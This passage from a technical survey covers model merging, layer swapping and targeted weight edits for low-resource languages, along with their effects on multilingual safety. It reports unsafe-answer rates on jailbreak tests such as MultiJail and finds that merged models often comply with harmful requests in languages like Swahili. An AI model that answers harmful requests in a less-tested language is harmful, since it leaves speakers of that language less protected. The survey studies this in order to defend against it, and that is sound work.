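The team varied λ on the 4-billion-parameter model. The average score on the Chichewa tests rose from 36.9 at λ = 0, which is plain Gemma, to a peak of 51.7 at λ = 0.7. English peaked at 66.4 at λ = 0.3 and then gradually declined. The average of the two languages was highest, at 58.1, when λ was 0.6, and the team used that λ for all its Chichewa models. At that setting, the merged model scored 50.9 in Chichewa, which implies about 65.3 in English, so each language was only about a point below its peak.

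Chichewa scores peak before λ = 1, so the merged model beat the Chichewa expert in Chichewa. Some of the Aya merges also outscored both of their parents. Zamir and colleagues apparently chose λ using the same tests they report, but the curve is flat enough near its peak that this matters little.

A larger worry is that ten of the Chichewa tests and a third of the pretraining text are machine translations. A model trained on a lot of translated Chichewa may score higher on such tests. But the merged model also improved on Belebele, where human translators wrote the passages. It scored 55.0%, while Gemma scored 29.0%, barely above guessing. The expert alone did worse than Gemma in many other languages, and merging restored performance in nearly all of them.

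### English safety tests for a Chichewa model

Zamir and colleagues used three English tests to check whether the merge kept Gemma's safety training. BBQ measures social bias, and ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts measure toxicity. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen, and lower scores are better on RealToxicityPrompts.

| 4-billion-parameter model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
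| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa expert | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa, merged | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori expert | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori, merged | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |

The experts did badly even though the team had removed toxic material from the pretraining text, so filtering the data was not enough without alignment. Merging recovered most of the loss. At 12 billion parameters, the merged models slightly beat Gemma on BBQ and ToxiGen. Their toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts were still about four times Gemma's at both sizes, though low in absolute terms.

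None of the tests is in Chichewa or Māori, and none asks the model to refuse a harmful request. A model could pass all three and still comply with harmful requests in Chichewa, perhaps more competently than Gemma. The team acknowledges that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They recommend safety data that reflects local norms, and a separate guard model to screen requests and answers in each language or small family of languages.

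The Tajik model *Soro* (2026) was also averaged with Gemma 3's instruction-tuned weights. Its developers chose the merging weights by accuracy on Tajik tests, which can't show whether the model lost English skill or safety.

### What happens to instruction following

Merging appeals to small language communities partly because they can do the expensive training once. When a company releases a better chat version of the same base model, they merge their adapted model with it. *Merge and Conquer* tested this approach without any instruction data in the new languages. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 (8B and 14B) on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, plus a little English to limit forgetting. They then merged each adapted model with the official instruction-tuned one.

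The table compares averaging, which is a linear merge, with addition, which is task arithmetic, the same operation as the chat vector. Each figure is the mean over the four languages, with each merged model tested in its own language. The last column is accuracy on IFEval, translated into each language.

| Model | Multiple-choice tests (%) | Translation (BLEU) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
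| **Llama 3.1 8B**, instruction-tuned | 59.8 | 22.0 | 53.7 |
| Merged by averaging | 63.8 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Merged by addition | 63.6 | 24.6 | 45.6 |
| **Qwen3 8B**, instruction-tuned | 56.0 | 19.7 | 71.3 |
| Merged by averaging | 60.8 | 23.0 | 58.2 |
| Merged by addition | 58.7 | 24.4 | 72.7 |

The paper's main results use averaging, which improved language skill but lowered instruction following by 7 to 13 points. On Qwen3 8B, addition caused no such loss and produced better translations, but scored two points lower on the multiple-choice tests. The paper's statement that merged models do not surpass the original at following instructions therefore depends on the merging method.

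The Llama results differed by language, which the averages don't show. Addition raised instruction following in Basque from 40.2% to 50.7% but lowered it in Galician from 58.7% to 35.0%. The merged Basque model was also comparable to an earlier Llama model trained on Basque text and English instructions together, which scored 46.8% on instruction following and nearly the same as the merged model on the multiple-choice tests.

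Some settings broke the model. Breadcrumbs, a method that discards the smallest and largest changes before merging, cut Llama's translation scores in Galician and Catalan to below 0.5. Addition also failed when the team scaled the language change by about 1.5 or more. They advise choosing the method case by case and keeping the scale between 0.5 and 1.

*Merge and Conquer* includes no safety tests. The merged model gets refusal and instruction following from the same set of weight changes, so a merge that loses 13 points on instruction following may well have lost some refusal behavior too.

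### Cantonese answers that did not end

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the original chat vector to two newer models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B-A3B. The second is a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The continued pretraining used 784 million tokens about Hong Kong or in Cantonese. Cantonese web pages made up only 5.4% of this data because people mostly write Cantonese in informal settings.

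On HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests on Hong Kong and general knowledge, the merged 8B model scored 69.5 and the official chat model 67.4. The gain came mostly from questions on local culture, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 66.7%. The larger merged model scored lower than its official counterpart, 74.4 against 76.3. The paper reports these overall differences as relative changes of +3.18% and −2.55%. The larger model also improved slightly on local culture, but its accuracy on the English exam MMLU fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

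The larger model had trouble ending about 4% of its answers to the English exam. If all of these were marked wrong, they would explain up to four of the six points lost. This is consistent with *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which found that merged models can produce stretches of degenerate text even when their overall scores improve.

One run at each size isn't enough to tell whether the mixture-of-experts design is to blame. Merging could upset the routing of tokens to experts, but the two merges also differed in other ways. The larger model's chat vector came from a later release built for reasoning, and the larger model already had more knowledge of Hong Kong, so continued pretraining had less to add.

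The merged models also inherited their source models' tendency to use certain languages, as Chinese-LLaMA had inherited English. When asked a mathematics question in Cantonese, the merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, which uses one character for two different Cantonese words, "only" and the counting word for eggs. Its answer was still correct, so a multiple-choice score would not reveal the problem.

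Cheng and colleagues trained the models to reason in Cantonese using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward that is lower when the reasoning is in the wrong language or script. The table shows the HKCanto-Eval average after each stage.

| Stage | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| Cantonese pretraining plus chat vector | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 61.9 |
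| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 73.2 |

Scarce alignment data can badly hurt a model during SFT. No large collection of Cantonese reasoning existed, so the team machine-translated much of its data, and the translated examples were short. A quarter of the 8B model's examples contained no reasoning, and after SFT the model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of answers. Reinforcement learning repaired much of the damage but used 1,697 GPU-hours, whereas the merge had required no training. Neither model regained the score it had after merging.

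The final models can reason in Cantonese, which the merged ones could not. The later scores are also somewhat too low because the models stopped answering with a bare letter. Even so, a team that only needs correct answers would do better to stop at the merge. HKCanto-Eval does not measure refusals, so it is unknown whether the Cantonese models kept Qwen's refusal behavior.

### Tiny Aya's region models

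Cohere's Tiny Aya tests merging under easier conditions, because every copy starts from a model that already knows the languages. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, pretrained a model of 3.35 billion parameters on 70 languages, then tuned it in two parallel ways:

1. **The global model.** SFT on data from all regions, followed by a deliberately small amount of preference training to teach the model its name and its supported languages and to maintain safety.
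2. **The region checkpoints.** SFT on one of three mixes. The first covers Europe, West Asia and Asia-Pacific, the second covers Europe, West Asia and Africa, and the third is for South Asia. All three include English and code, and English makes up 46% of the South Asian mix, against 17% or 18% of the others.

The regional checkpoints were better in their own languages but could be less safe and less consistent at following instructions, so the team merged each one with the global model. They used SimMerge to help choose among linear merging, SLERP and TIES, and tried several blending ratios. For each region, they picked the merge with the best average across its languages, also considering its weakest language and an internal safety test. The released models are Water (Europe and Asia-Pacific), Earth (Africa and West Asia) and Fire (South Asia).

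On translation out of English, the region models beat the global model in every region, with gains in character overlap with the reference ranging from 1.7 points in Africa to 5.5 in South Asia. This comparison with the global model doesn't show how much of the region checkpoints' own gain the merge lost. Specialising also hurts performance elsewhere, as Fire and Water do much worse than the global model in African languages.

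The safety table has two MultiJail columns, covering ten languages, and two from XSTest, which is only in English. The table includes Gemma 3 4B for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe answers, weakest language | Safe answers, mean | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 87.0 | 91.1 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Earth | 77.5 | 87.8 | 10.4 | 19.0 |
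| Fire | 78.1 | 90.0 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| Water | 82.9 | 89.7 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.9 | 88.7 | 3.6 | 44.0 |

Salamanca and colleagues report that merging with the global model made all three region checkpoints safer, especially Fire and Earth. The released models are still less safe than the global model. Their mean safety rate across languages is only 1 to 3 points lower, but the rate in the weakest language is 4 to 9.5 points lower, so speakers who were already least protected lose the most. Earth and Fire are also less safe in their weakest language than Gemma is in its own.

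The comparison with Gemma is also biased toward Tiny Aya. Cohere's Command A model judged which MultiJail answers were safe, and it had also combined the answers of several teacher models into much of Tiny Aya's training data. Tiny Aya was therefore graded by the same standard of safety it had learned in training. This matters less for comparing the Tiny Aya models with each other.

All four models over-refuse more than Gemma does, and their rates are almost identical, so merging doesn't seem to have changed over-refusal in English. It could differ in Hindi or Swahili, which XSTest doesn't cover.

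The Tiny Aya models were safest in languages for which the SFT data included examples. The team's explanation is that a model needs to see safe Swahili answers to answer safely in Swahili. If they are right, developers probably can't skip alignment data. Tiny Aya had such answers because stronger models could generate them, which is not true of every language.

### How unsafe behaviour passes through a merge

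A language-adapted model usually has little or no safety training, and merging can pass that weakness on to the merged model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they transfer misalignment along with expertise.

BYOL found a smaller safety loss from merging. The Chichewa expert scored 42.5 on ToxiGen and Gemma scored 81.5. A merge with 60% of the expert scored 77.6, compared with about 58 if safety had blended in proportion to the weights. The expert had gone through SFT, which may have helped. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their pretrained versions, which had no such training, and ToxiGen scores fell until they settled near the pretrained model's level of 43% to 60%.

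That paper argues that the fall adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. This reasoning applies to a malicious user who can choose between models, but not to a Malawian health service that deploys a merged chatbot believing it behaves like the chat model it came from.

Some merging methods use example data to set their merging weights. These methods normally optimise only for expertise, so the merged model may refuse fewer harmful requests in exchange for a better domain score. Hammoud and colleagues propose generating synthetic examples of both safety and the expert's domain, then optimising the merge on both sets, treating safety as another skill to maximise. In their experiments, the resulting models were strong in both safety and domain expertise.

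For a Chichewa merge, the domain would be Chichewa, and the safety examples would presumably have to be in Chichewa too. With English examples, the search could produce a model that refuses harmful requests in English but complies with them in Chichewa, and BYOL's English tests would not catch this. Generating good Chichewa refusals is the hard part. The same problem arose for Aya 101 in Scottish Gaelic, where the model used to write the refusals often complied with the harmful request.

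Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that interpolating between the weight changes of a specialist model and those of an aligned model made the specialist safer while preserving its usefulness (*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*). *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, 2025) merges only selected layers to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened.

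## Swapping layers between a safety-trained model and a language-trained model

Layer swapping combines a safety-trained copy of a model with a language-trained copy by taking each layer whole from one or the other. This avoids the dilution that comes from blending the two copies' weights in every layer. It works only if safety and language skills sit largely in different layers.

Llama 3.1 8B passes text through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention module, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module. In models trained mostly on English, the early layers seem to convert other languages into a shared internal form close to English. The middle layers mostly operate on that form, and the last layers convert the result back into the user's language. This division is rough, but some earlier results fit it. Gain and colleagues' translation models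 differed most in the last layer, and *Specializing Without Forgetting* found that resetting six late layers damaged translation far more than resetting six middle ones.

### Layer Swapping for mathematics

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) used this division to improve mathematical performance in languages without mathematics training data. They tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

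Language training changed the attention modules most, especially in the first and last few layers. Mathematics training left the first 16 layers largely unchanged. When the team reset the first five and last two layers of the maths experts to their original weights, the experts kept their gains. The reset is stronger evidence than the size of the changes because it directly tests whether a maths expert needs its own outer layers.

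The merged model takes its bottom three to five layers and up to two top layers from the language expert, and most of the rest from the maths expert. The team also averaged the two experts in a few layers at each boundary, but this made no significant difference. The table shows percentage accuracy on MGSM, averaged over several versions of each expert, with the best settings for each kind of merge.

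| Model | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| Language expert | 24.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Maths expert | 29.5 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| Averaged weights | 29.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Layer Swapping | 32.8 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

Swapping layers beat plain averaging in all four languages, but it clearly beat both experts only in Swahili and Telugu. In Japanese, the maths expert alone did better than the swapped model.

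Swapping's advantage over training on mixed data is less certain. In Swahili, models trained on both datasets together averaged 32.1%, against 32.4% for swapping with default settings. Bandarkar and colleagues emphasise the best single models, which scored 32.8% with joint training and 37.2% with swapping. But they picked the best of three jointly trained models and the best of nine merged pairs, each with several possible settings, so there were many more chances for a swapped model to score high.

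Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with four models in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Average accuracy on MGSM was 19.0% before training, 20.4% after training on mixed data and 21.5% after swapping layers. The differences between methods were statistically significant overall, but the gap between swapping and mixed-data training was 1.1 points, or about three of MGSM's 250 questions.

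Bandarkar and Peng also tried to avoid wasted training by freezing, from the start, the layers that the merge would discard. The merged models then averaged only 20.4%. They think training works better when it can adjust more weights, even if some of the changes are unnecessary. They also found that a language expert's reading score predicted the quality of the merged model better than its maths score in the same language, so developers can screen experts with a reading test that takes little compute.

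### Scoring a module

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, replaced the maths expert with a safety expert. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 English safety examples, and tuned separate copies on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. Instead of fixing in advance which layers come from which expert, they decide from the weights:

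$$n = \frac{\|\theta_{\text{expert}} - \theta_{\text{base}}\|}{\|\theta_{\text{base}}\|}, \qquad p = \frac{n}{\sum n}, \qquad d = p_{\text{safe}} - p_{\text{lang}}$$

Here n is the size of an expert's change to a module, relative to the module's original weights. Dividing n by its sum over all modules gives p, the module's share of that expert's total change. If d is above 0.001, the merged model takes the safety expert's module. If d is below −0.001, it takes the language expert's. Otherwise it takes the average of the two.

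Suppose safety training changed the attention module in layer 15 by 0.3%, and the changes across all 64 modules add up to 15%. The module's share is 0.3/15 = 0.020. Language training changed the same module by 0.45%, but its changes add up to 30%, for a share of 0.015. The score is the difference between the shares, +0.005, so the merged model takes the safety version even though language training changed this module more. The score compares where each expert concentrated its changes and does not depend on how much it changed overall.

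Suppose another module has shares of 0.0160 and 0.0154. The difference of 0.0006 is below the threshold, so the method averages the two versions, as a linear merge with equal weights would.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe this selection as activation analysis, but it uses only the weights, so developers don't need prompts to compute it. However, a large change isn't necessarily a useful one, and the method has no equivalent of the earlier reset test. The patterns were also less clear than for mathematics. Safety training changed the middle layers most, as expected, but the contrast with language training was weaker in Bengali and Swahili.

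### Unsafe rates in four languages

The table gives the percentage of responses on MultiJail that Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled unsafe. The fixed swap uses the same layers in every language. For Llama, it takes the bottom eight and top four layers from the language expert.

| | Before tuning | Language expert | Mixed data | Fixed swap | Module-wise swap | Safety expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
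| **Llama 3.1 8B**, Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 32.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 44.3 | 33.4 |
| Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 42.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Mean | 46.0 | 53.9 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| **Qwen3 8B**, Korean | 10.7 | 44.6 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Bengali | 32.0 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
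| Swahili | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Telugu | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| Mean | 41.4 | 51.9 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

Language tuning made both models less safe, and swapping in safety modules more than reversed that loss on average. On Llama, the swap also beat training on mixed data by 7 points. That comparison may have put mixing at a disadvantage. If the team simply pooled the two datasets, safety examples made up less than 3% of the mixture, compared with 15% in the Aya experiments.

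The scoring rule added little to the fixed swap. On Llama, the average unsafe rate was 31.4% with the rule and 31.5% without it, because a large improvement in Korean offset worse results in Bengali and Swahili. Using the scores to swap whole layers instead of modules also gave 31.4%. Shin and Hwang report that this layer-wise version beat the fixed swap in 14 of 20 comparisons, but the 20 include averages and count the same answers twice, once for each of two judges.

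Other fixed layouts could do better still. The team tried nine on Llama in Bengali. Taking the bottom six and top four layers from the language expert gave an unsafe rate of 17.8% according to the second judge and an average skill score of 44.1, compared with 22.3% and 44.7 for the module-wise swap. The automatic method's main advantage is that developers don't have to search for a layout in each language.

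The gains on Qwen were much smaller because a swap can only transfer refusals that the safety expert already gives in the target language, and Qwen's English safety training helped mainly in English. It cut the unsafe rate in English from 21.9% to 1.9%, but the average in the other four languages stayed at about 41%. In Swahili, the unsafe rate was about 73% or higher under every method.

### Skill after swapping

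These are the average scores for the same models, in percent. The exam average covers Korean, Bengali and Swahili, and the other two averages also include Telugu.

| | Exam (MMMLU) | Reading (Belebele) | Mathematics (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, before tuning | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Language expert | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| Safety expert | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Mixed data | 35.2 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
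| Module-wise swap | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |
| **Qwen3 8B**, before tuning | 38.4 | 70.2 | 52.8 |
| Language expert | 38.7 | 70.1 | 53.8 |
| Safety expert | 40.7 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| Mixed data | 39.1 | 70.0 | 54.9 |
| Module-wise swap | 40.7 | 70.6 | 56.4 |

Swapping layers raises Llama's reading average by less than one point. The original model's scores for the four languages average 55.1, but the paper gives the average as 50.1, which would make the gain nearly six points.

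On Llama, the swapped model scored about 1.6 points higher than the safety expert on the exam and in reading, and 2.0 points higher in mathematics, but its unsafe rate was also 7.2 points higher. Many developers would choose the safety expert. Part of the problem is that the language experts had little language skill for the swap to preserve. They were worse than the original Llama on the exam and in mathematics, and only slightly better at reading.

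Qwen's exam gain is also doubtful. It comes almost entirely from Bengali, where accuracy rose from 17.4% to 24.5%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably became better at giving its answer in the expected format. Shin and Hwang did not test translation or over-refusal, and over-refusal is the main risk of taking modules from a model tuned only on safety data.

### Two judges that disagree about Swahili

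Shin and Hwang also labelled every answer with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba. They compared both judges with human labels on answers to 50 prompts in each language. The table shows Llama's unsafe rate before tuning and after the module-wise swap.

| | Gemma's labels (%) | Qwen3Guard's labels (%) | Gemma's agreement with people (%) | Qwen3Guard's agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
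| Korean | 37.8 → 15.8 | 36.1 → 15.6 | 88 | 100 |
| Bengali | 42.8 → 32.0 | 36.6 → 22.3 | 80 | 86 |
| Swahili | 55.9 → 44.3 | 14.7 → 13.1 | 64 | 70 |
| Telugu | 47.4 → 33.5 | 42.8 → 26.4 | 76 | 86 |

The two judges, Gemma and Qwen3Guard, gave nearly the same results in Korean. In Swahili, Gemma labeled nearly four times as many answers unsafe as Qwen3Guard did before tuning, and only Gemma's labels showed a clear improvement afterward. Neither judge is reliable in Swahili, because their agreement with the human labels was close to the 50% or so expected from random guessing. The human labels are also imperfect because annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations, which can be fluent even when the original Swahili was muddled.

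In one example from the paper, a user asks in Swahili how to damage a colleague's reputation at work, and Shin and Hwang present the swapped model's reply as a safer answer. Read literally, the reply begins "No, I can give information about ways to harm" a person, then offers advice on working respectfully. The model probably dropped a negation. A judge could reasonably call this reply a refusal, an offer to help or nonsense.

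A breakdown by type of harm supports the less favourable reading. In Swahili, the swapped Llama was no safer than the original in 11 of 18 categories, and less safe in five of those, including weapons and misinformation.

### Changing only selected parts

Three other methods change a much smaller part of the model than swapping, which replaces whole modules. They choose that part for its role in safety or in handling a language. The table gives average unsafe rates and skill scores before and after each method, in percent. The evaluations use different judges and languages, and sparse weight editing has a different safety test, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable.

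| Method and model | What changes | Unsafe rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module-wise swap, Llama 3.1 8B | Whole modules | 46.0 → 31.4 | Mathematics 51.5 → 50.7 |
| *Soteria*, Llama 3.1 8B | About 3% of the weights | 41.5 → 22.0 | English exam 73.0 → 72.9 |
| Sparse weight editing, Llama 3.2 3B | Weights feeding selected neurons | 13.5 → 8.2 | Mathematics 32.8 → 32.8 |
| Safety pathways, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% of the weights | 34.9 → 4.6 | Mathematics 40.7 → 40.9 |

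*Soteria* changes attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module. Its method has three steps:

1. **Find the heads.** The researchers prompt the model in one language with examples of a simple task, such as naming capital cities, but shuffle the answers so that the examples mislead it. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer becomes much more probable, the head matters for that language.
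2. **Isolate the harm.** They train a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers and subtract the original weights, which gives a task vector for harmful behaviour.
3. **Subtract it.** They subtract a scaled version of this vector from the original model, but only in the output weights of the chosen heads.

The unsafe rates in the table are for a version that uses one set of heads for all 12 languages. On Llama, this version cut the rate from 52% to 22% in Tamil but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. The team reports lower rates in every language and model, but on its second safety test, the unsafe rate for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, rose in five languages, including Thai, where it went from 5% to 16%.

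The team measured skill only in English, where exam scores barely changed. The method edits heads that help the model handle particular languages, so damage would be most likely in those languages.

Sparse weight editing, from Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, needs no gradient training. The team first finds safety neurons, which respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons overlap heavily between high-resource languages and much less in low-resource ones. The team then solves for the change Δ to the weights feeding them:

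$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|X_{\text{harm}}\Delta - D\|^2 + \gamma\,\|X_{\text{safe}}\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

X_harm holds the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in other languages, and D is the gap between the neurons' responses to those prompts and to their English versions. If a neuron responds with 5 to an English question about bombs and 1 to the Bengali version, the gap is 4, and the first term favours a change that closes it. The second term penalises any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. Limiting the rank of Δ reduces overfitting to the few examples available. The problem has an exact solution, so one calculation gives the edit.

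Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts per language. On Llama 3.2 3B, unsafe answers fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew. Safety in Hebrew also got slightly worse on the 1B version, but it improved on every Qwen model. Mathematics and exam scores mostly stayed within a point of the original, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-3B, whose exam score fell from 47.2% to 44.9%.

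How well the edit preserves skill depends on the two sets of examples used to compute it. On Llama 3.2 1B, leaving out one set cut the mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0%, and leaving out the other cut it to 0.1%. On most of the Qwen models, the edit was weaker than training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 60, while MPO, a preference-training method for multilingual safety, reduced them to 25. Using both reduced them to 11, so the edit may be most useful as an addition to training.

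### Training the safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, look for connections between safety neurons instead of treating each one separately. They link two safety neurons in adjacent layers if both tend to be active on harmful prompts, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. The linked neurons form a language's safety pathway. Part of the English pathway also appears in the pathways of other languages, and this shared part matters for refusals. When the team replaced the shared neurons' activity with their average for harmless prompts, Qwen3 8B's unsafe rate on MultiJail rose from 43.9% to 79.0%. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had almost no effect.

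They then trained only the weights in the English pathway, using harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe rate fell from 52.4% to 2.0% in Korean, from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. GPT-4o judged the responses. Its starting rate for Swahili is between the 55.9% from Gemma and the 14.7% from Qwen3Guard, which judged the same model on the same test. The fall to 5.7% is large enough that judge error is unlikely to explain all of it.

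Choosing the right weights mattered more for Qwen3 than for Llama. In a wider comparison across 12 languages, training a random set of weights the same size as the pathway cut Llama's unsafe rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the pathway cut it to 5.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the safety data. On Qwen3, the random set cut the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while the pathway cut it to 8.3%.

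Average mathematics and exam scores on Llama and Qwen changed by about a point or less. Tuning all the weights reduced skill more, but the team trained that baseline for five passes instead of three and at 2.5 times the learning rate. Some of the pathway method's advantage may therefore come from its shorter training and lower learning rate.

On XSTest, over-refusal fell slightly for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. Miao and colleagues call these rates comparable to the original models', which understates the change for Qwen3.

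The method still needs translated safety data for some models. With English data alone, Gemma's unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, but Qwen3's was 23.4%, compared with 8.3% when the data included translations. The paper lists Qwen3's original rate as 15.2%, but its figures for MultiJail and a second test appear to be switched. If so, the original rate was 22.8%, and English data alone did not make Qwen3 safer in other languages, much like Shin and Hwang's safety expert.

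Developers may not need translations into every language, however. When the team left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the average unsafe rate in the omitted languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali's rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, still the highest of the five languages tested.

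## Reasoning in English to answer in other languages

Layer swapping relies on a multilingual model processing a Swahili question mostly in an internal form close to English. In English-pivot reasoning, the model uses English explicitly by translating the question or writing its reasoning in English, and then answers in Swahili. This lets developers use the model's English skill instead of building the same skill in every language.

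### Why models reason better in English

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and most of the examples that teach it to do this are in English. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, note that very few public datasets contain long reasoning in other languages, and that those few are mostly mathematics. Weak command of a language also causes more errors in long reasoning, because one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

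Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, had open models answer the same questions while reasoning either in English or in the question's language. Reasoning in English was generally more accurate, and the gap was larger for low-resource languages. It was also much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, than on the school problems in MGSM.

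Much of the difficulty lies in reading the question. In *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2026) translated MGSM questions into English with Google Translate but still had Qwen2.5 models reason and answer in the original language. The table gives accuracy in percent with the original question, then with the English one, counting only answers in the right language.

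| Model | Swahili | Korean | Thai | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 16.0 → 63.1 | 69.7 → 74.5 | 80.2 → 78.1 | 79.9 → 82.3 | 80.7 → 84.3 |
| 14 billion | 45.0 → 74.5 | 77.9 → 81.2 | 87.6 → 84.8 | 88.8 → 83.1 | 90.0 → 88.3 |
| 72 billion | 68.0 → 85.5 | 83.9 → 82.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 | 88.3 → 85.5 | 91.6 → 91.5 |

Translating questions into English helped greatly in Swahili, even for the largest model. In the other four languages, that model did no better with English questions and often did worse. The test also favours translation, because MGSM's questions were originally written in English and Google Translate largely restores the original wording. A question first written in Swahili might lose more meaning when translated.

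Lim and colleagues mainly studied the language of an outline, a short description of the problem's structure that the model writes before solving it. Across 19 low-resource languages, translating the question raised the smallest model's accuracy from 34.0% to 58.1%, and an English outline added only 2.0 points. With untranslated questions, English outlines beat outlines in five other languages on average, but a Thai outline beat an English one by 2.8 points for Lao, a related language, and a Korean outline beat it by 6.3 points for Basque, which has similar word order. When the team sampled several answers per question, the Basque gain shrank to 2.8 points and an 8.6-point gain for Maltese with Russian outlines vanished. English is a reasonable default for the outline, but better translation would improve accuracy far more.

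### One Swahili question by two routes

Suppose a user asks in Swahili, "Basi linaondoka saa mbili asubuhi. Safari inachukua masaa matatu. Litafika saa ngapi?" The user wants to know when a bus will arrive if it leaves at *saa mbili* in the morning and travels for three hours. Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from about sunrise, so *saa mbili*, literally "hour two", means eight o'clock. The right answer is *saa tano*, or eleven o'clock.

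In the translate-then-solve design, the model or a separate translator first writes the whole question in English, with the bus leaving at eight. The model adds three hours to get eleven, and a last step translates this back into Swahili as *saa tano*. If the translator instead writes that the bus leaves at "two in the morning", a solver that receives only the English text will answer five in the morning. Even if that answer is translated perfectly into Swahili, the arrival time will be six hours too early.

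In the think-in-English design, the model reads the Swahili question and immediately starts reasoning in English. It might convert *saa mbili asubuhi* to 8 a.m., add three hours and reply in Swahili. The original wording stays in the model's input, so the model can return to it if something looks odd. But the user gets a Swahili answer with reasoning in English.

### Align to the Pivot

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested question alignment, the forerunner of the trained versions, on Llama 2 and other models in *The Power of Question Alignment in Multilingual Reasoning*. They first trained the model to translate mathematics questions from nine languages into English, then trained it on 395,000 English questions with English solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6% on MGSM, against 38.4% without the translation stage, but it almost always replied in English. Adding translation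 from English into other languages to the second stage raised the share of replies in the question's language from 9.7% to 52.3%, but accuracy fell.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Align to the Pivot*, wanted solutions in the user's language. They combined the two languages in one training target, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log P_\theta\big(Q_{\text{En}}^{(j)},\, A_T^{(j)} \mid Q_T^{(j)}\big)$$

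For each example j, Q_T is the question in the user's language T, Q_En is its English translation and A_T is the worked solution in language T. The probability of the pair splits into two factors, so each term of the loss equals

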